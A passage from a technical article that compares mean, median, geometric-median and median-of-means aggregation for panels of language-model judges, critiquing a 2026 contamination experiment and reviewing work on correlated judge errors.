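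Other clean scores could reverse that order, so average errors are more informative. Suppose clean errors are normal with a small standard deviation σ on each attribute, and one bad judge's scores are far away in the direction of (0, 5). With three clean judges, the RMSE over both attributes is 1.07σ for the coordinate-wise median and 1.13σ for the geometric median. With two clean judges, the values are 1.41σ and 1.36σ, so the example gives little reason to prefer either rule.

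The geometric median has a better worst case than the coordinate-wise median on a panel of three. If two judges are within r of the truth, the geometric median's error is at most 1.15r, whereas the coordinate-wise median's can reach 1.41r when those two judges are wrong on different attributes.

Acharya and colleagues also consider bad judges who give the lowest or highest score on each attribute at random. The coordinate-wise median then has no bias on a large panel with symmetric clean scores, because as many bad scores fall below the truth as above it. This contradicts their claim that the median's bias is at least proportional to the contamination rate.

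The coordinate-wise median is much safer than the geometric median when faults affect single attributes. Suppose a clean judge gives (2.5, 2.5), but parsing errors turn a second judge's scores into (1000, 2.5) and a third's into (2.5, 1000). The coordinate-wise median is (2.5, 2.5), because each attribute has only one bad score. The geometric median is about (213, 213), because two of the three score pairs contain an error.

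On large panels, which median is less biased also depends on how many attributes are affected. Suppose a small fraction α of judges give extremely high scores on j of five attributes. The bias is about 2.35ασ for the geometric median, whatever j is, and 1.25ασ√j for the coordinate-wise median. The coordinate-wise median is less biased only if the fault affects three or fewer attributes.

The geometric median also depends on the units. Rescaling one attribute from 0–4 to 0–100 can change the result on all the others, which doesn't happen with the coordinate-wise median. As Vardi and Zhang note, the geometric median isn't affine equivariant. Acharya and colleagues list affine equivariance among its properties, but their proof covers only shifts, rotations and reflections.

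Minsker compared error guarantees for the two medians in a related problem, where each vector is the average of a separate block of data. The geometric median had the better guarantee only with at least 165 attributes at 90% confidence, or 15,806 at 99%. These guarantees are upper bounds on the error, so the geometric median could still be more accurate with fewer attributes, but Acharya and colleagues' benchmarks have at most five.

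### Medians of means

A median of means splits the N scores into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. It is designed for data with an expected value but also occasional extreme values, or a lopsided distribution that would bias the plain median. The earlier judges who gave only 3s and 1s had an expected score of 2.5 but a large-panel median of 3. With many blocks of 25 such judges, the median of means is 2.52.

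Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that the median of means is accurate. Suppose the scores have variance σ² and are split into k blocks of b scores each. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block's average differs from the expected value by more than 2σ/√b with probability at most 1/4. The median of these averages can be off by that much only if at least half of them are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8).

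For 95% confidence, the median of means requires 24 blocks, or 48 judges with two per block. Its error bound is then 9.8σ/√N, which is worse than the 4.5σ/√N that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the ordinary mean. The median of means has the better guarantee only for failure probabilities below about 0.6%.

A single Cauchy score leaves its block's average without an expected value, and an extreme one makes that average useless. Bad scores in half of the blocks are enough to break the median of means, so its breakdown point is ⌈k/2⌉/N for N scores in k blocks. With twelve judges in four blocks, two bad scores can break it, whereas the plain median tolerates five. At a contamination rate of 30%, even a block of two has a 51% chance of containing a bad score.

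If all the scores are Cauchy-distributed, averaging within blocks does not reduce their spread, so the median of means of 100 judges in 20 blocks is exactly as reliable as the plain median of 20 judges.

Lugosi and Mendelson require at least two scores per block, so a panel of three can form only one block, and the median of means is then just the mean. With one score per block, it is the median. Splitting the panel into a pair and a single judge doesn't help, because the median of two block averages is their midpoint, which one bad score can move without limit.

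With equal blocks, the median of means needs at least eight judges to be more precise than the plain median. Four blocks of two have an efficiency of 0.84 on clean normal scores, compared with 0.74 for the plain median, but they tolerate one bad score instead of three. A trimmed mean with m = 1 also tolerates one bad score and is more precise than either.

The median of means is more useful for combining results across items. The panel median of three judges who give Cauchy scores at random has infinite variance, so a few items can distort a benchmark average. Lugosi and Mendelson also state a guarantee for data with infinite variance if some moment of order above 1 is finite, as it is here. At 95% confidence, this guarantee requires 30 blocks, which is easy with 1,000 independent items.

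### Choosing a rule

The last column of the table gives the smallest panel on which each rule tolerates one bad score and has some advantage over the plain median. For the median itself, only the first condition applies.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Tuning needed | Smallest useful panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, or coordinate-wise median | ⌈N/2⌉/N on each attribute | None | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, by rank | (m + 1)/N | Number m to drop from each end | 5 |
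| Trimmed mean, by distance from the original mean | 2/N | Number to discard | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, by distance from a recomputed mean | (c + 1)/N, up to ⌈N/2⌉/N | Number c to discard | 3 |
| Geometric median | ⌈N/2⌉/N, counting judges | None, apart from numerical settings | 3, with two or more attributes |
| Median of means | ⌈k/2⌉/N | Number k of blocks | 8, in four blocks of two |

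## The 2026 experiment on language-model judges

Acharya and colleagues compared three of these rules, the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, on scores from actual language models. RoPoLL, the name in their title, is their term for a panel whose scores are combined by the geometric median. They also announce a comparison with the trimmed mean, but their results for language-model judges don't include one. The team inserted most of the bad scores itself, at rates it chose.

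### How the experiment worked

The team used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as judges. They ranged from Gemma-4B, with 4 billion parameters, to Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion. The team gave them all the same scoring instructions and ran them at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

The judges scored items from three public datasets:

- HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 answers that trained human annotators had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
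- UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes, so a judge does well on it by agreeing with GPT-4.
- HelpSteer 3 supplied pairs of answers with a human preference between them. The judges scored both answers, and the team reduced the result to one number between −4 and 4.

The papers give different sizes for the HelpSteer 3 sample. The longer one gives 2,017 items in its description of the experiment but 100 in a later table, and the workshop version gives 100 throughout. The smaller number is probably right, because both versions put the total at about 28,000 judge-item pairs, and the other two datasets, with 1,000 items each, account for 26,000 of them. Adding 100 items with 16 judges (three Claude models also scored this dataset) gives 27,600, whereas 2,017 items would bring the total to more than 50,000.

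From the 13 judges, the team formed four panels of three.

| Panel | Judges | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Qwen3-32B, Nemotron-30B, Gemma-27B | 89 billion |
| Mixed | Qwen3-32B, Gemma-12B, Nemotron-9B | 53 billion |
| Small | Ministral-14B, Gemma-12B, Nemotron-12B | 38 billion |
| Tiny | Nemotron-9B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-4B | 21 billion |

The team randomly replaced each judge's scores on individual items with bad ones, at a fixed rate of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. This follows Huber's model. No judge was bad on every item, and some items have no bad scores while others have two or three. At the 0% rate, the team dropped scores that had failed to parse. At every other rate it replaced them with bad ones, so the true rate is slightly higher than the stated one. On HelpSteer 2 the difference is negligible (about 40.4% instead of 40%).

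The experiment used four kinds of bad score. "Zeros" sets every attribute to 0, and "inverted" gives the mirror image of the true scores. "Bimodal-random" randomly sets each attribute to the bottom or the top of the scale. "Cauchy-far" is the only attack that doesn't limit the size of a score.

### Random extreme scores

The clearest result within the scale comes from bimodal-random. With 30% of scores replaced on HelpSteer 2, the Small panel had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, a reduction of about 19%. The abstract on the conference's page for the paper claims a reduction of one to three orders of magnitude for both this kind of attack and heavy-tailed ones. The measured results support that claim only for the heavy-tailed attack.

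Acharya and colleagues draw more attention to a comparison with Mistral-Large-3, which had an RMSE of 1.55 when 30% of its own scores were replaced. The Small panel had a lower RMSE with an eighteenth of the parameters, and so did the panel's mean. Of the panel's total advantage of 0.37, about 0.10 came from using a panel and 0.27 from changing how its scores were combined. The comparison also assumes that a model with 675 billion parameters fails as often as one with 12 billion, although Acharya and colleagues expect larger models to fail less.

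The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on this attack. Acharya and colleagues explain this the same way as their (0, 5) example. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that the difference comes from items on which two of the three judges are bad. Suppose the true score is 2 on all five attributes, the sound judge is exactly right, and each bad judge gives a 0 or a 4 at random on each attribute. The two bad judges agree on about half of the attributes, and there the coordinate-wise median equals their score. The geometric median takes all the attributes together, so the bad judges' disagreements on some attributes limit how far they pull it on the others. The average squared error per attribute is 2.0 for the coordinate-wise median, 0.89 for the mean and 0.63 for the geometric median.

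If that is the main reason, the geometric median's advantage depends on the bad judges disagreeing with each other. It would disappear if a shared fault gave them the same wrong scores.

### Zeros and inverted scores

Under zeros and inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median differed by at most about 0.3 in RMSE for the Medium panel. The longer paper is unclear about which rule did better. One passage says the geometric median kept an advantage, and another says only that the two rules were within ±0.3 of each other.

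Acharya and colleagues say the gap is small because these attacks are "mean-preserving", which they say happens when the bad score falls at the midpoint of the scale. That can't be right for zeros, because 0 is the lowest score on the HelpSteer 2 scale and below the lowest on UltraFeedback's. If the true score is 2.5 and 30% of scores become 0, the mean is 0.75 too low on average.

A better explanation is that the median also does badly at these rates. Suppose that the sound judges are exactly right and that every bad score on an item is the same distance D from the truth, in the same direction. With three judges and a contamination rate of α, the expected squared errors are

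mean: D²[α² + α(1 − α)/3]

median: D²(3α² − 2α³).

The mean's error is proportional to the number of bad scores. The median has no error when one judge is bad and an error of D when two or three are. The same is true of the geometric median, because when two of three judges give the same vector, that vector is the geometric median.

The two errors are equal at α = 1/6, and the median's is smaller below that rate and larger above it. With D = 2.5, the RMSE at a rate of 10% is 0.50 for the mean and 0.42 for the median. At 30% the values are 1.00 and 1.16, and at 50% they are 1.44 and 1.77. These gaps are about the size that Acharya and colleagues report, but the mean has the lower error at most of the rates they tested. Errors by the sound judges could change the order, so this doesn't prove that the mean won. But it makes the abstract's claim that the geometric median "dominates" on every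 biased kind of corruption hard to accept, since a panel that sometimes receives zeros is biased.

### Clean scores and harmless noise

With no bad scores, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and 0.9% higher in the median setting. This is much less than the 16% that theory gives for the median of three judges with independent normal errors, probably because these judges' errors were not independent. An error that all three judges share affects the mean and the median equally, so the choice of rule matters only for the part of the error that differs between judges.

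The team also ran a control to check that the geometric median's advantage came from biased scores and not just from imprecise ones. It replaced judges' scores with the true score plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. The mean did slightly better than the other two rules, but all three became more accurate as the replacement rate rose. On HelpSteer 2, the individual judges had clean RMSEs of roughly 0.95 to 1.25, so the noisy scores were more accurate than the ones they replaced. The control confirms that averaging suits unbiased errors, but it is more like replacing judges with better ones than adding noise to a sound panel.

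Acharya and colleagues recommend panels of about three judges, because on HelpSteer 2 the error fell sharply from one judge to three and a fourth made little difference. They tested panel size only up to four judges and not under the cauchy-far attack. The median of four scores can withstand only one bad score, the same as the median of three, so the small effect of a fourth judge is little evidence of what a fifth would add. At a contamination rate of 30%, a panel of four has enough bad scores to break the median on 34.8% of items, and a panel of five on 16.3%.

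### The Cauchy attack

The differences were much larger under cauchy-far. For the Medium panel, the mean's RMSE exceeded the geometric median's by one to three orders of magnitude on all three datasets at every rate from 10% up. The largest gap was on HelpSteer 2 at a rate of 40%, where the mean's RMSE was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2, a ratio of about 540. The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median, and on HelpSteer 3 the two are identical because there is only one attribute.

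The direction of this result is clear, but the ratio of 540 is much less meaningful because RMSE is a poor measure of Cauchy errors. RMSE normally estimates the square root of the expected squared error, and the estimate gets more accurate as the number of items grows. Under cauchy-far, the mean's expected squared error is infinite. Any one experiment still gives a finite RMSE, but that value doesn't stabilize as items are added, and a second run with new random numbers could easily give one several times larger or smaller.

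The rest of this analysis is not in Acharya and colleagues' papers. It uses their attack formula with a scale of γ = 10 for HelpSteer 2 and assumes the sound judges are exactly right, which makes little difference compared with errors in the hundreds.

As before, the chance that the panel's mean is off by more than a large amount t on one attribute is about

2αγ/(πt),

which is 2.5/t at α = 0.4. With 1,000 items and five attributes, there are n = 5,000 such errors. Because the tail falls only as 1/t, the sum of their squares grows as n² instead of n. For large n, the sum has approximately the same distribution as 2(αγn)²/(πZ²), where Z is a standard normal value. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

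RMSE ≈ αγ√(2n/π) / |Z|.

The RMSE is about 226/|Z|, where Z is standard normal. Half of all standard normal values have an absolute value below 0.674, so the median RMSE is 226/0.674, or about 335. Half of all repetitions of the experiment would give an RMSE between about 196 and 708. One in 20 would give more than 3,600, and about one in 27 would give at least 4,951.

If the team had instead computed the RMSE from the length of the whole five-attribute error vector, all of these values would be √5 times as large, and the typical RMSE would be about 750. The UltraFeedback results rule this out, at least for that dataset. Gemma-4B was off by an average of 0.81 to 0.94 on each of the four attributes, which would make its vector RMSE at least 1.78. The RMSEs plotted for the individual judges reach only about 1.35, so they must be errors per attribute.

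The published figure of 4,951 is therefore about fifteen times the typical value for its setting. This doesn't suggest a mistake, because Acharya and colleagues single out the largest gap among 15 settings (three datasets, each at five contamination rates). If each setting used fresh random numbers, the chance of at least one reaching 4,951 would be about 23%.

The largest gap came at 40% contamination rather than 50%, which is another sign of chance. The typical RMSE of the mean is proportional to the contamination rate, so it should be highest at 50%. But a single run at 40% has about a 43% chance of giving a higher RMSE than a single run at 50%. The published curves show one value at each rate, without error bars, so a reader can't tell whether a difference between two rates is real or due to chance.

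One score may account for most of the RMSE of 4,951. A bad score of about 1.05 million, on one attribute of one item, would shift the panel's mean by 350,000 and produce that RMSE even if the other 4,999 errors were zero. Without that score, the RMSE would probably be a few hundred.

### A ratio that depends on the number of items

The formula also contains √n, so the mean's typical RMSE doubles when the number of items quadruples, even if the judges and the attack stay the same. The confusion over the size of the HelpSteer 3 sample therefore matters. Under the same attack at 40%, with the scale set by the range of scores the team observed on that dataset, the mean's typical RMSE is about 61 for 100 items and about 272 for 2,017.

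Under this attack, the mean and both medians of three judges have infinite expected squared error, so that measure can't support the claim by Acharya and colleagues that any rule with a positive breakdown point beats averaging "unconditionally". In practice the medians are much steadier than the mean. For the coordinate-wise median, which is easier to analyse, the typical RMSE at 40% on HelpSteer 2 is about 10, and quadrupling the number of items raises it by only about 7%.

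The typical ratio between the mean and the coordinate-wise median is about 35 with 1,000 items and would be about 65 with 4,000. A team could get a ratio of 540 from a typical run by using enough items.

The workshop paper describes the geometric median as staying "bounded" under the attack. Its RMSE of 9.2 was far below the mean's 4,951, but still too large to be useful for grading answers on a scale from 0 to 4. A program that ignored the answers and always gave a 2 would never be off by more than 2, so its RMSE would be less than a quarter of the geometric median's.

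The reason is the 35% of items on which two or three of the three scores are bad. These items account for nearly all of the coordinate-wise median's typical RMSE of 10. An RMSE of 9.2 is therefore far too high to describe the items on which the panel worked, and it mostly reflects the size of the errors on a few of the others.

### More informative measures

The table gives four other measures of how often each rule fails and by how much, none of which depends on the largest error. The setting is the same, HelpSteer 2 at a rate of 40%, and the sound judges are again assumed to be exactly right.

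| Measure | Mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Typical RMSE with 1,000 items | 335 | 10 |
| Median absolute error | 4.5 | 0 |
| Error exceeded in 5% of cases | 51 | 17 |
| Share of cases off by more than 1 point | 73% | 23% |

Only the first row depends on the number of items. In the last two rows, the median is about three times as good as the mean, far less than 540 times. The values for real judges would be higher, because sound judges are sometimes off by more than a point too, so an evaluator would have to compare them with the same panel's results on clean scores.

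The median absolute error also has a weakness, since it doesn't reflect errors in the worse half of cases. At a contamination rate of 10%, 73% of items have no bad score, so the median absolute error is zero for both rules and the attack seems harmless. But the share of cases off by more than one point is about 25% for the mean and 1.7% for the median. The median's advantage is therefore larger at this lower rate, at about fifteen to one.

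For a panel that grades answers on a five-level scale, that share seems the most useful single number. It is easy to interpret, and an error of a million counts the same as an error of two, which is reasonable when both make the grade worthless. A developer who uses the panel to pick the best of many candidates also needs the high quantiles, such as the error exceeded in 0.1% of cases, because one absurd score can decide the winner.

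Repeating the attack many times with different random numbers would also help. The median RMSE over 1,000 repetitions is stable, unlike the RMSE of a single run, and the spread would show how much of the difference between two contamination rates is due to chance. Acharya and colleagues have released the judges' scores, the reference labels and the code that inserts the bad scores, so this would take little compute and wouldn't require running the language models again.

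## Do real judge panels fail this way?

Most judges score on a fixed scale, so the mean of their scores always has an expected value. Changing one of N scores on a scale from 0 to K moves the mean by at most K/N. On a 0-to-4 scale, that limit is 1.33 points with three judges and 0.36 with eleven. Poisson made the same objection about errors of observation, and it is correct for any panel whose scores stay on the scale.

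### Clipping the Cauchy attack

A program can enforce the scale by clipping, which moves any score outside the scale to the nearest endpoint. If the true score is 2.5 on a 0-to-4 scale, a clipped cauchy-far score is 4 about 72% of the time and 0 about 21% of the time. Replacing one exactly right score on a panel of three with this clipped score shifts the mean by about 0.6 (root mean square) and never by more than 0.83.

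The program has to clip the scores before it averages them. If three judges give 1000, 2.4 and 2.8, clipping each score at 4 first gives a mean of 3.07, but clipping only the mean gives 4. The median is 2.8 either way.

The table shows the RMSE of three judges under the clipped attack, again with a true score of 2.5 and sound judges who are exactly right.

| Contamination rate | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
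| 10% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Without clipping, the typical values at 40% were 335 for the mean and 10 for the median. With clipping, the mean is more accurate than the median at rates above about 26%. The median's large advantage in the 2026 experiment therefore depends on scores that a simple range check would catch.

Dropping scores that fall outside the scale works better than clipping them, because clipping turns an obvious fault into a plausible 0 or 4. About 94% of cauchy-far scores fall outside the scale. At a contamination rate of 40%, dropping them leaves about 4% of the remaining scores contaminated, but about 5% of items lose all three scores.

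### Scores outside the scale in practice

Giving a judge a scale doesn't guarantee that the recorded scores will stay within it. Acharya and colleagues define the parser, the program that reads the judge's answer, as a function that can return any real number. The lowest score in their HelpSteer 2 data is −1, on a scale that starts at 0. But that is only one point outside the scale, and the scores on their other two datasets stayed within range.

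Their data give a rough upper limit on how common Cauchy-like faults were. The 13 judges each scored 1,000 HelpSteer 2 answers on five attributes, and every score was between −1 and 4. A cauchy-far fault would almost certainly put at least one of the five scores outside that range. This never happened in 13,000 judge-item pairs, so the rate of such faults was below about one in 4,300 at 95% confidence, unless the parser had already capped the high scores.

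Ordinary parsing failures were much more common. They averaged 0.59% on HelpSteer 2, 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, and zero on UltraFeedback. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3 items, which accounts for about three quarters of that dataset's average. The other twelve judges averaged about 0.9%. Small models aren't the only ones at risk. Including the three Claude models that also scored HelpSteer 3 raises the average to 6.0%, which implies that those three averaged about 17%.

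All of these failures produce zeros, not Cauchy values. On HelpSteer 2, 0 is the worst possible score. On HelpSteer 3, where scores run from −4 to 4, 0 means that neither answer is better, so a failed judge's score looks the same as a tie.

Other researchers have had to handle similar faults. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) asked models to rate summaries on five-level scales with different starting points, lowered any score above the maximum to the maximum, and gave unreadable answers the lowest score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), judges on a 1-to-10 scale sometimes gave a 0 or an 11, but more than half of each judge's failures were answers in words, such as "well done", or answers that hit the length limit before reaching a score. The study excluded all of them.

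How often judges fail depends heavily on the task. Kohli asked nine leading models for one-word answers, and fewer than 0.1% of them were unreadable. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that failure rates varied strongly with the language and the prompt. Some judges in that study returned correctly formatted answers with empty fields, which a carelessly written program could read as zeros.

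Evaluators can prevent most of these failures. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with five judges, makes each judge fill in a fixed template, which eliminates parsing failures, and repeats failed calls up to three times. A template that only requires a number would still accept 1000, so the template should also set the allowed range. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, records unreadable verdicts as missing and leaves them out. This is usually better than entering a zero, because having fewer judges makes the panel's score noisier but doesn't bias it.

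The out-of-range scores in these studies lie just beyond the ends of the scale, so there is little evidence that scores from judges who follow a rubric have anything like a Cauchy distribution. There is more reason to worry about one where no scale exists, as with reward models, whose scores can be any number, or juries that set damages.

### When the median moves more

On a fixed scale, one judge can move the median more than the mean. Suppose three judges give 1, 2.5 and 4. If the second judge changes 2.5 to 4, the median rises by 1.5 and the mean by 0.5. The median was that judge's score, so it rises with that score until it reaches the next judge's score, while the mean rises by a third of the change.

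The worst case for the median is a panel split between the two ends of the scale. If six of eleven judges give 0 and five give 4, one judge who switches from 0 to 4 moves the median from 0 to 4, but the mean only from 1.82 to 2.18. On a scale from 0 to K, one judge can move the median of any odd panel by as much as K, but the mean of N judges by at most K/N. The median still lies within the range of the sound scores, but this guarantees little when those scores are 4 points apart.

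Less extreme disagreement can also favour the mean. Suppose one of three judges always gives a score D above the truth, and the other two have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. If D is large enough that the bad score is nearly always the highest, the median's expected squared error is about σ², as before, while the mean's is (D² + 2σ²)/9.

The mean is more accurate than the median unless D exceeds about 2.6σ. Errors that the two sound judges share lower this threshold, but not below 2.2σ.

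The HelpSteer 2 judges had clean RMSEs of roughly 0.95 to 1.25. If judges had independent errors that large, a bad score would have to be 2.5 to 3.3 points from the truth before the median became more accurate than the mean. On a 0-to-4 scale, a score can be at most 2.5 points from a true score of 2.5, so the mean would be about as accurate as the median, or better, even if the bad judge always gave 0. The median is the better rule only when the sound judges agree closely, and noisy judges on a short scale may not agree closely enough.

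### Coarse scales and ties

Many judging scales have only a few levels. *UQLM* (2025), a Python package for estimating how much to trust a language model's answers, lets judges score on two, three or five levels or on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. It reports the average, minimum and median of their scores. With two levels, the median of an odd panel is the majority vote and the mean is the share of judges who voted for the higher level.

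With three judges and five score levels, the median has five possible values and the mean has 13, so the median produces more ties. It can also hide real differences that the mean would show. Suppose the judges' impressions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each judge rounds to a whole number. If one answer deserves 2.1 and another 2.4, the median of a large panel is 2 for both, but the means are about 2.10 and 2.40 because more judges round up to 3 for the better answer.

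*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures this effect with a single judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the paper compares using the median and the mean of that distribution to choose the better of two answers. With GPT-4o and nine score levels, the median tied on 17% of pairs in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The mean picked the right answer in 70% of those ties, and overall accuracy was 88.0% for the mean and 84.6% for the median. With 99 levels, the median tied on only 9% of pairs, and the gap narrowed to 86.7% for the mean and 85.2% for the median. These results describe one judge's uncertainty rather than a panel's scores, but ties arise from the same arithmetic in both cases.

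Coarse scales also help the median in one respect. When two of three judges give the same score, the third can't move the median. This is likely when scores bunch together, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings bunch near the top of the scale. If two judges give a 4 and a failed parser adds a 0, the median is 4 and the mean is 2.67. But if the third judge just scores every answer too high, the scores are so close together that it hardly matters whether we use the mean or the median.

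### Judges that make the same mistakes

The Cauchy result concerns one bad judge among sound, independent ones. Kohli's study suggests that shared mistakes are a more common problem. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had 100 human labels, and Kohli took the most common one as correct.

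The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

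The figure of two effective votes comes from a formula for the effective number of judges,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, it gives 2.18. However many judges join the panel, N_eff can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies was little help, since the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

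Kohli then tried other ways to combine the votes. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and another weights judges by their measured accuracy. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than majority vote on another.

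Acharya and colleagues apply the same formula to numerical scores, but they use correlations between the scores where the formula needs correlations between the judges' errors. They report average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which would limit even an infinite panel to about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. Two judges with independent errors still have correlated scores because both respond to the quality of the answer. If quality and each judge's error have the same variance, their scores correlate at 0.5.

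The second measure is closer to what the formula requires. It measures whether judges tend to come within a given distance of the reference score on the same items, and gives correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. It still doesn't measure shared error directly, since two judges who miss by 2 points in opposite directions count as failing together, although their errors cancel in the mean. A mistake in the reference score also makes every judge look wrong at once.

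### Why a shared error defeats both rules

Suppose each judge's score is y* + B + eᵢ, where y* is the true score, B is an error that all the judges share on that item and eᵢ is judge i's own error. Then

mean = y* + B + mean(e₁, …, e_N)

median = y* + B + median(e₁, …, e_N).

A bias B shared by every judge shifts both the mean and the median by exactly B, as it would any translation-equivariant rule. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, for example, the judges agree as closely as before and no score looks like an outlier.

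Shared errors also make the choice between the mean and the median matter less. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it from the shared error B. With three judges, the RMSE is 0.82 for the mean and 0.85 for the median. The median's RMSE is 4% higher, compared with 16% higher when errors are independent. Adding judges can't bring either RMSE below 0.71.

The median also protects less against bad scores when judges fail together. With three judges and a contamination rate of 10%, bad scores are a majority on 2.8% of items if the judges fail independently. If they fail independently on half of the items and all fail or all work on the other half, the figure rises to 6.4%. With eleven judges, it rises from 0.03% to about 5%. A shared cause of failure is plausible because Acharya and colleagues define a panel as judges with different models but the same instructions and parser.

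### Methods that model shared errors

Some newer methods try to separate quality from shared bias. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that hidden factors, such as quality and length, influence many judges at once. Their method for numerical scores starts from the covariance matrix, which records how the judges' scores vary together across items. It splits the inverse of this matrix into

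Θ = S − L,

where S is sparse and represents direct links between pairs of judges, and L has low rank and represents the few hidden factors. By default, the method treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

With 11 to 20 small models as judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets and the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference datasets. Its headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Simple averaging also did much better than the vote on that dataset, and CARE improved on averaging by about 9%. Across the six scoring datasets, it improved on averaging by 17%.

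CARE goes wrong if the strongest shared factor isn't quality. *VoirDire* proves that this is a limit of the data and not just of CARE. Suppose two independent, normally distributed factors influence the scores equally strongly. Exchanging the labels "quality" and "length" gives the same distribution of scores, so we couldn't tell which factor is quality even with unlimited scores.

*VoirDire* therefore adds an experiment that changes the length or formatting of some answers, while trying to preserve their quality, and has the same judges score both versions. The changes in score show which patterns of agreement come from surface features, and the method gives those patterns less weight. On HelpSteer2, the mean absolute error was 0.981 for averaging, 0.998 for CARE and 0.951 for *VoirDire*. On Yelp reviews, the improvement was much larger, from 1.089 for averaging to 0.694 for CARE and 0.508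 for *VoirDire*. The method corrects only biases that resemble the ones it tests, and it fails if a rewrite changes the quality of the answer.

Both methods still need protection against extreme scores because they end in a weighted sum, which a single unbounded score can move without limit if its weight isn't zero. *VoirDire* also favours weights that make the combined score vary across items, so a judge with one enormous score could receive most of the weight. Evaluators therefore need to remove out-of-range scores before using *VoirDire*.

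For yes-or-no verdicts, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics in which each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to agree. The couplings can differ between items whose true label is yes and items whose true label is no, so the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the label. With six judges, the method was more accurate than a majority vote on all three tasks:

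| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

They also prove that voting rules that assume independence can keep a fixed error rate no matter how many judges join, even if every judge is better than chance. In their example, judges agree strongly when the true label is yes, but sometimes they all agree on no, and a voting rule gets those items wrong. A rule that accounts for this pattern treats strong agreement in either direction as a sign of yes, and its error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. This works only because agreement is stronger for one label than for the other.

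Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. The Ising results suggest this is too pessimistic in general, because N_eff describes how much a simple average reduces noise, and a rule that uses the pattern of agreement can sometimes recover more. Kohli didn't test CARE or an Ising model, so we don't know how much of the 22-point gap they would close.

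Labelled examples are a more dependable remedy because they show directly which judges are wrong and in which direction. Li used them to turn the verdicts of many judges into a probability that one answer is better than another. On RewardBench 2, the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the five most accurate. Removing weak judges could improve accuracy before this calibration, but afterwards even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is useful, because the program can learn to reverse its verdicts.

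The same idea works for a constant bias in numerical scores. If the gap between the panel's score and the label has a standard deviation of 1, 100 labelled items are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.2 at 95% confidence. Subtracting this estimate improves both the mean and the median, but it can't remove a shared error that varies between items.
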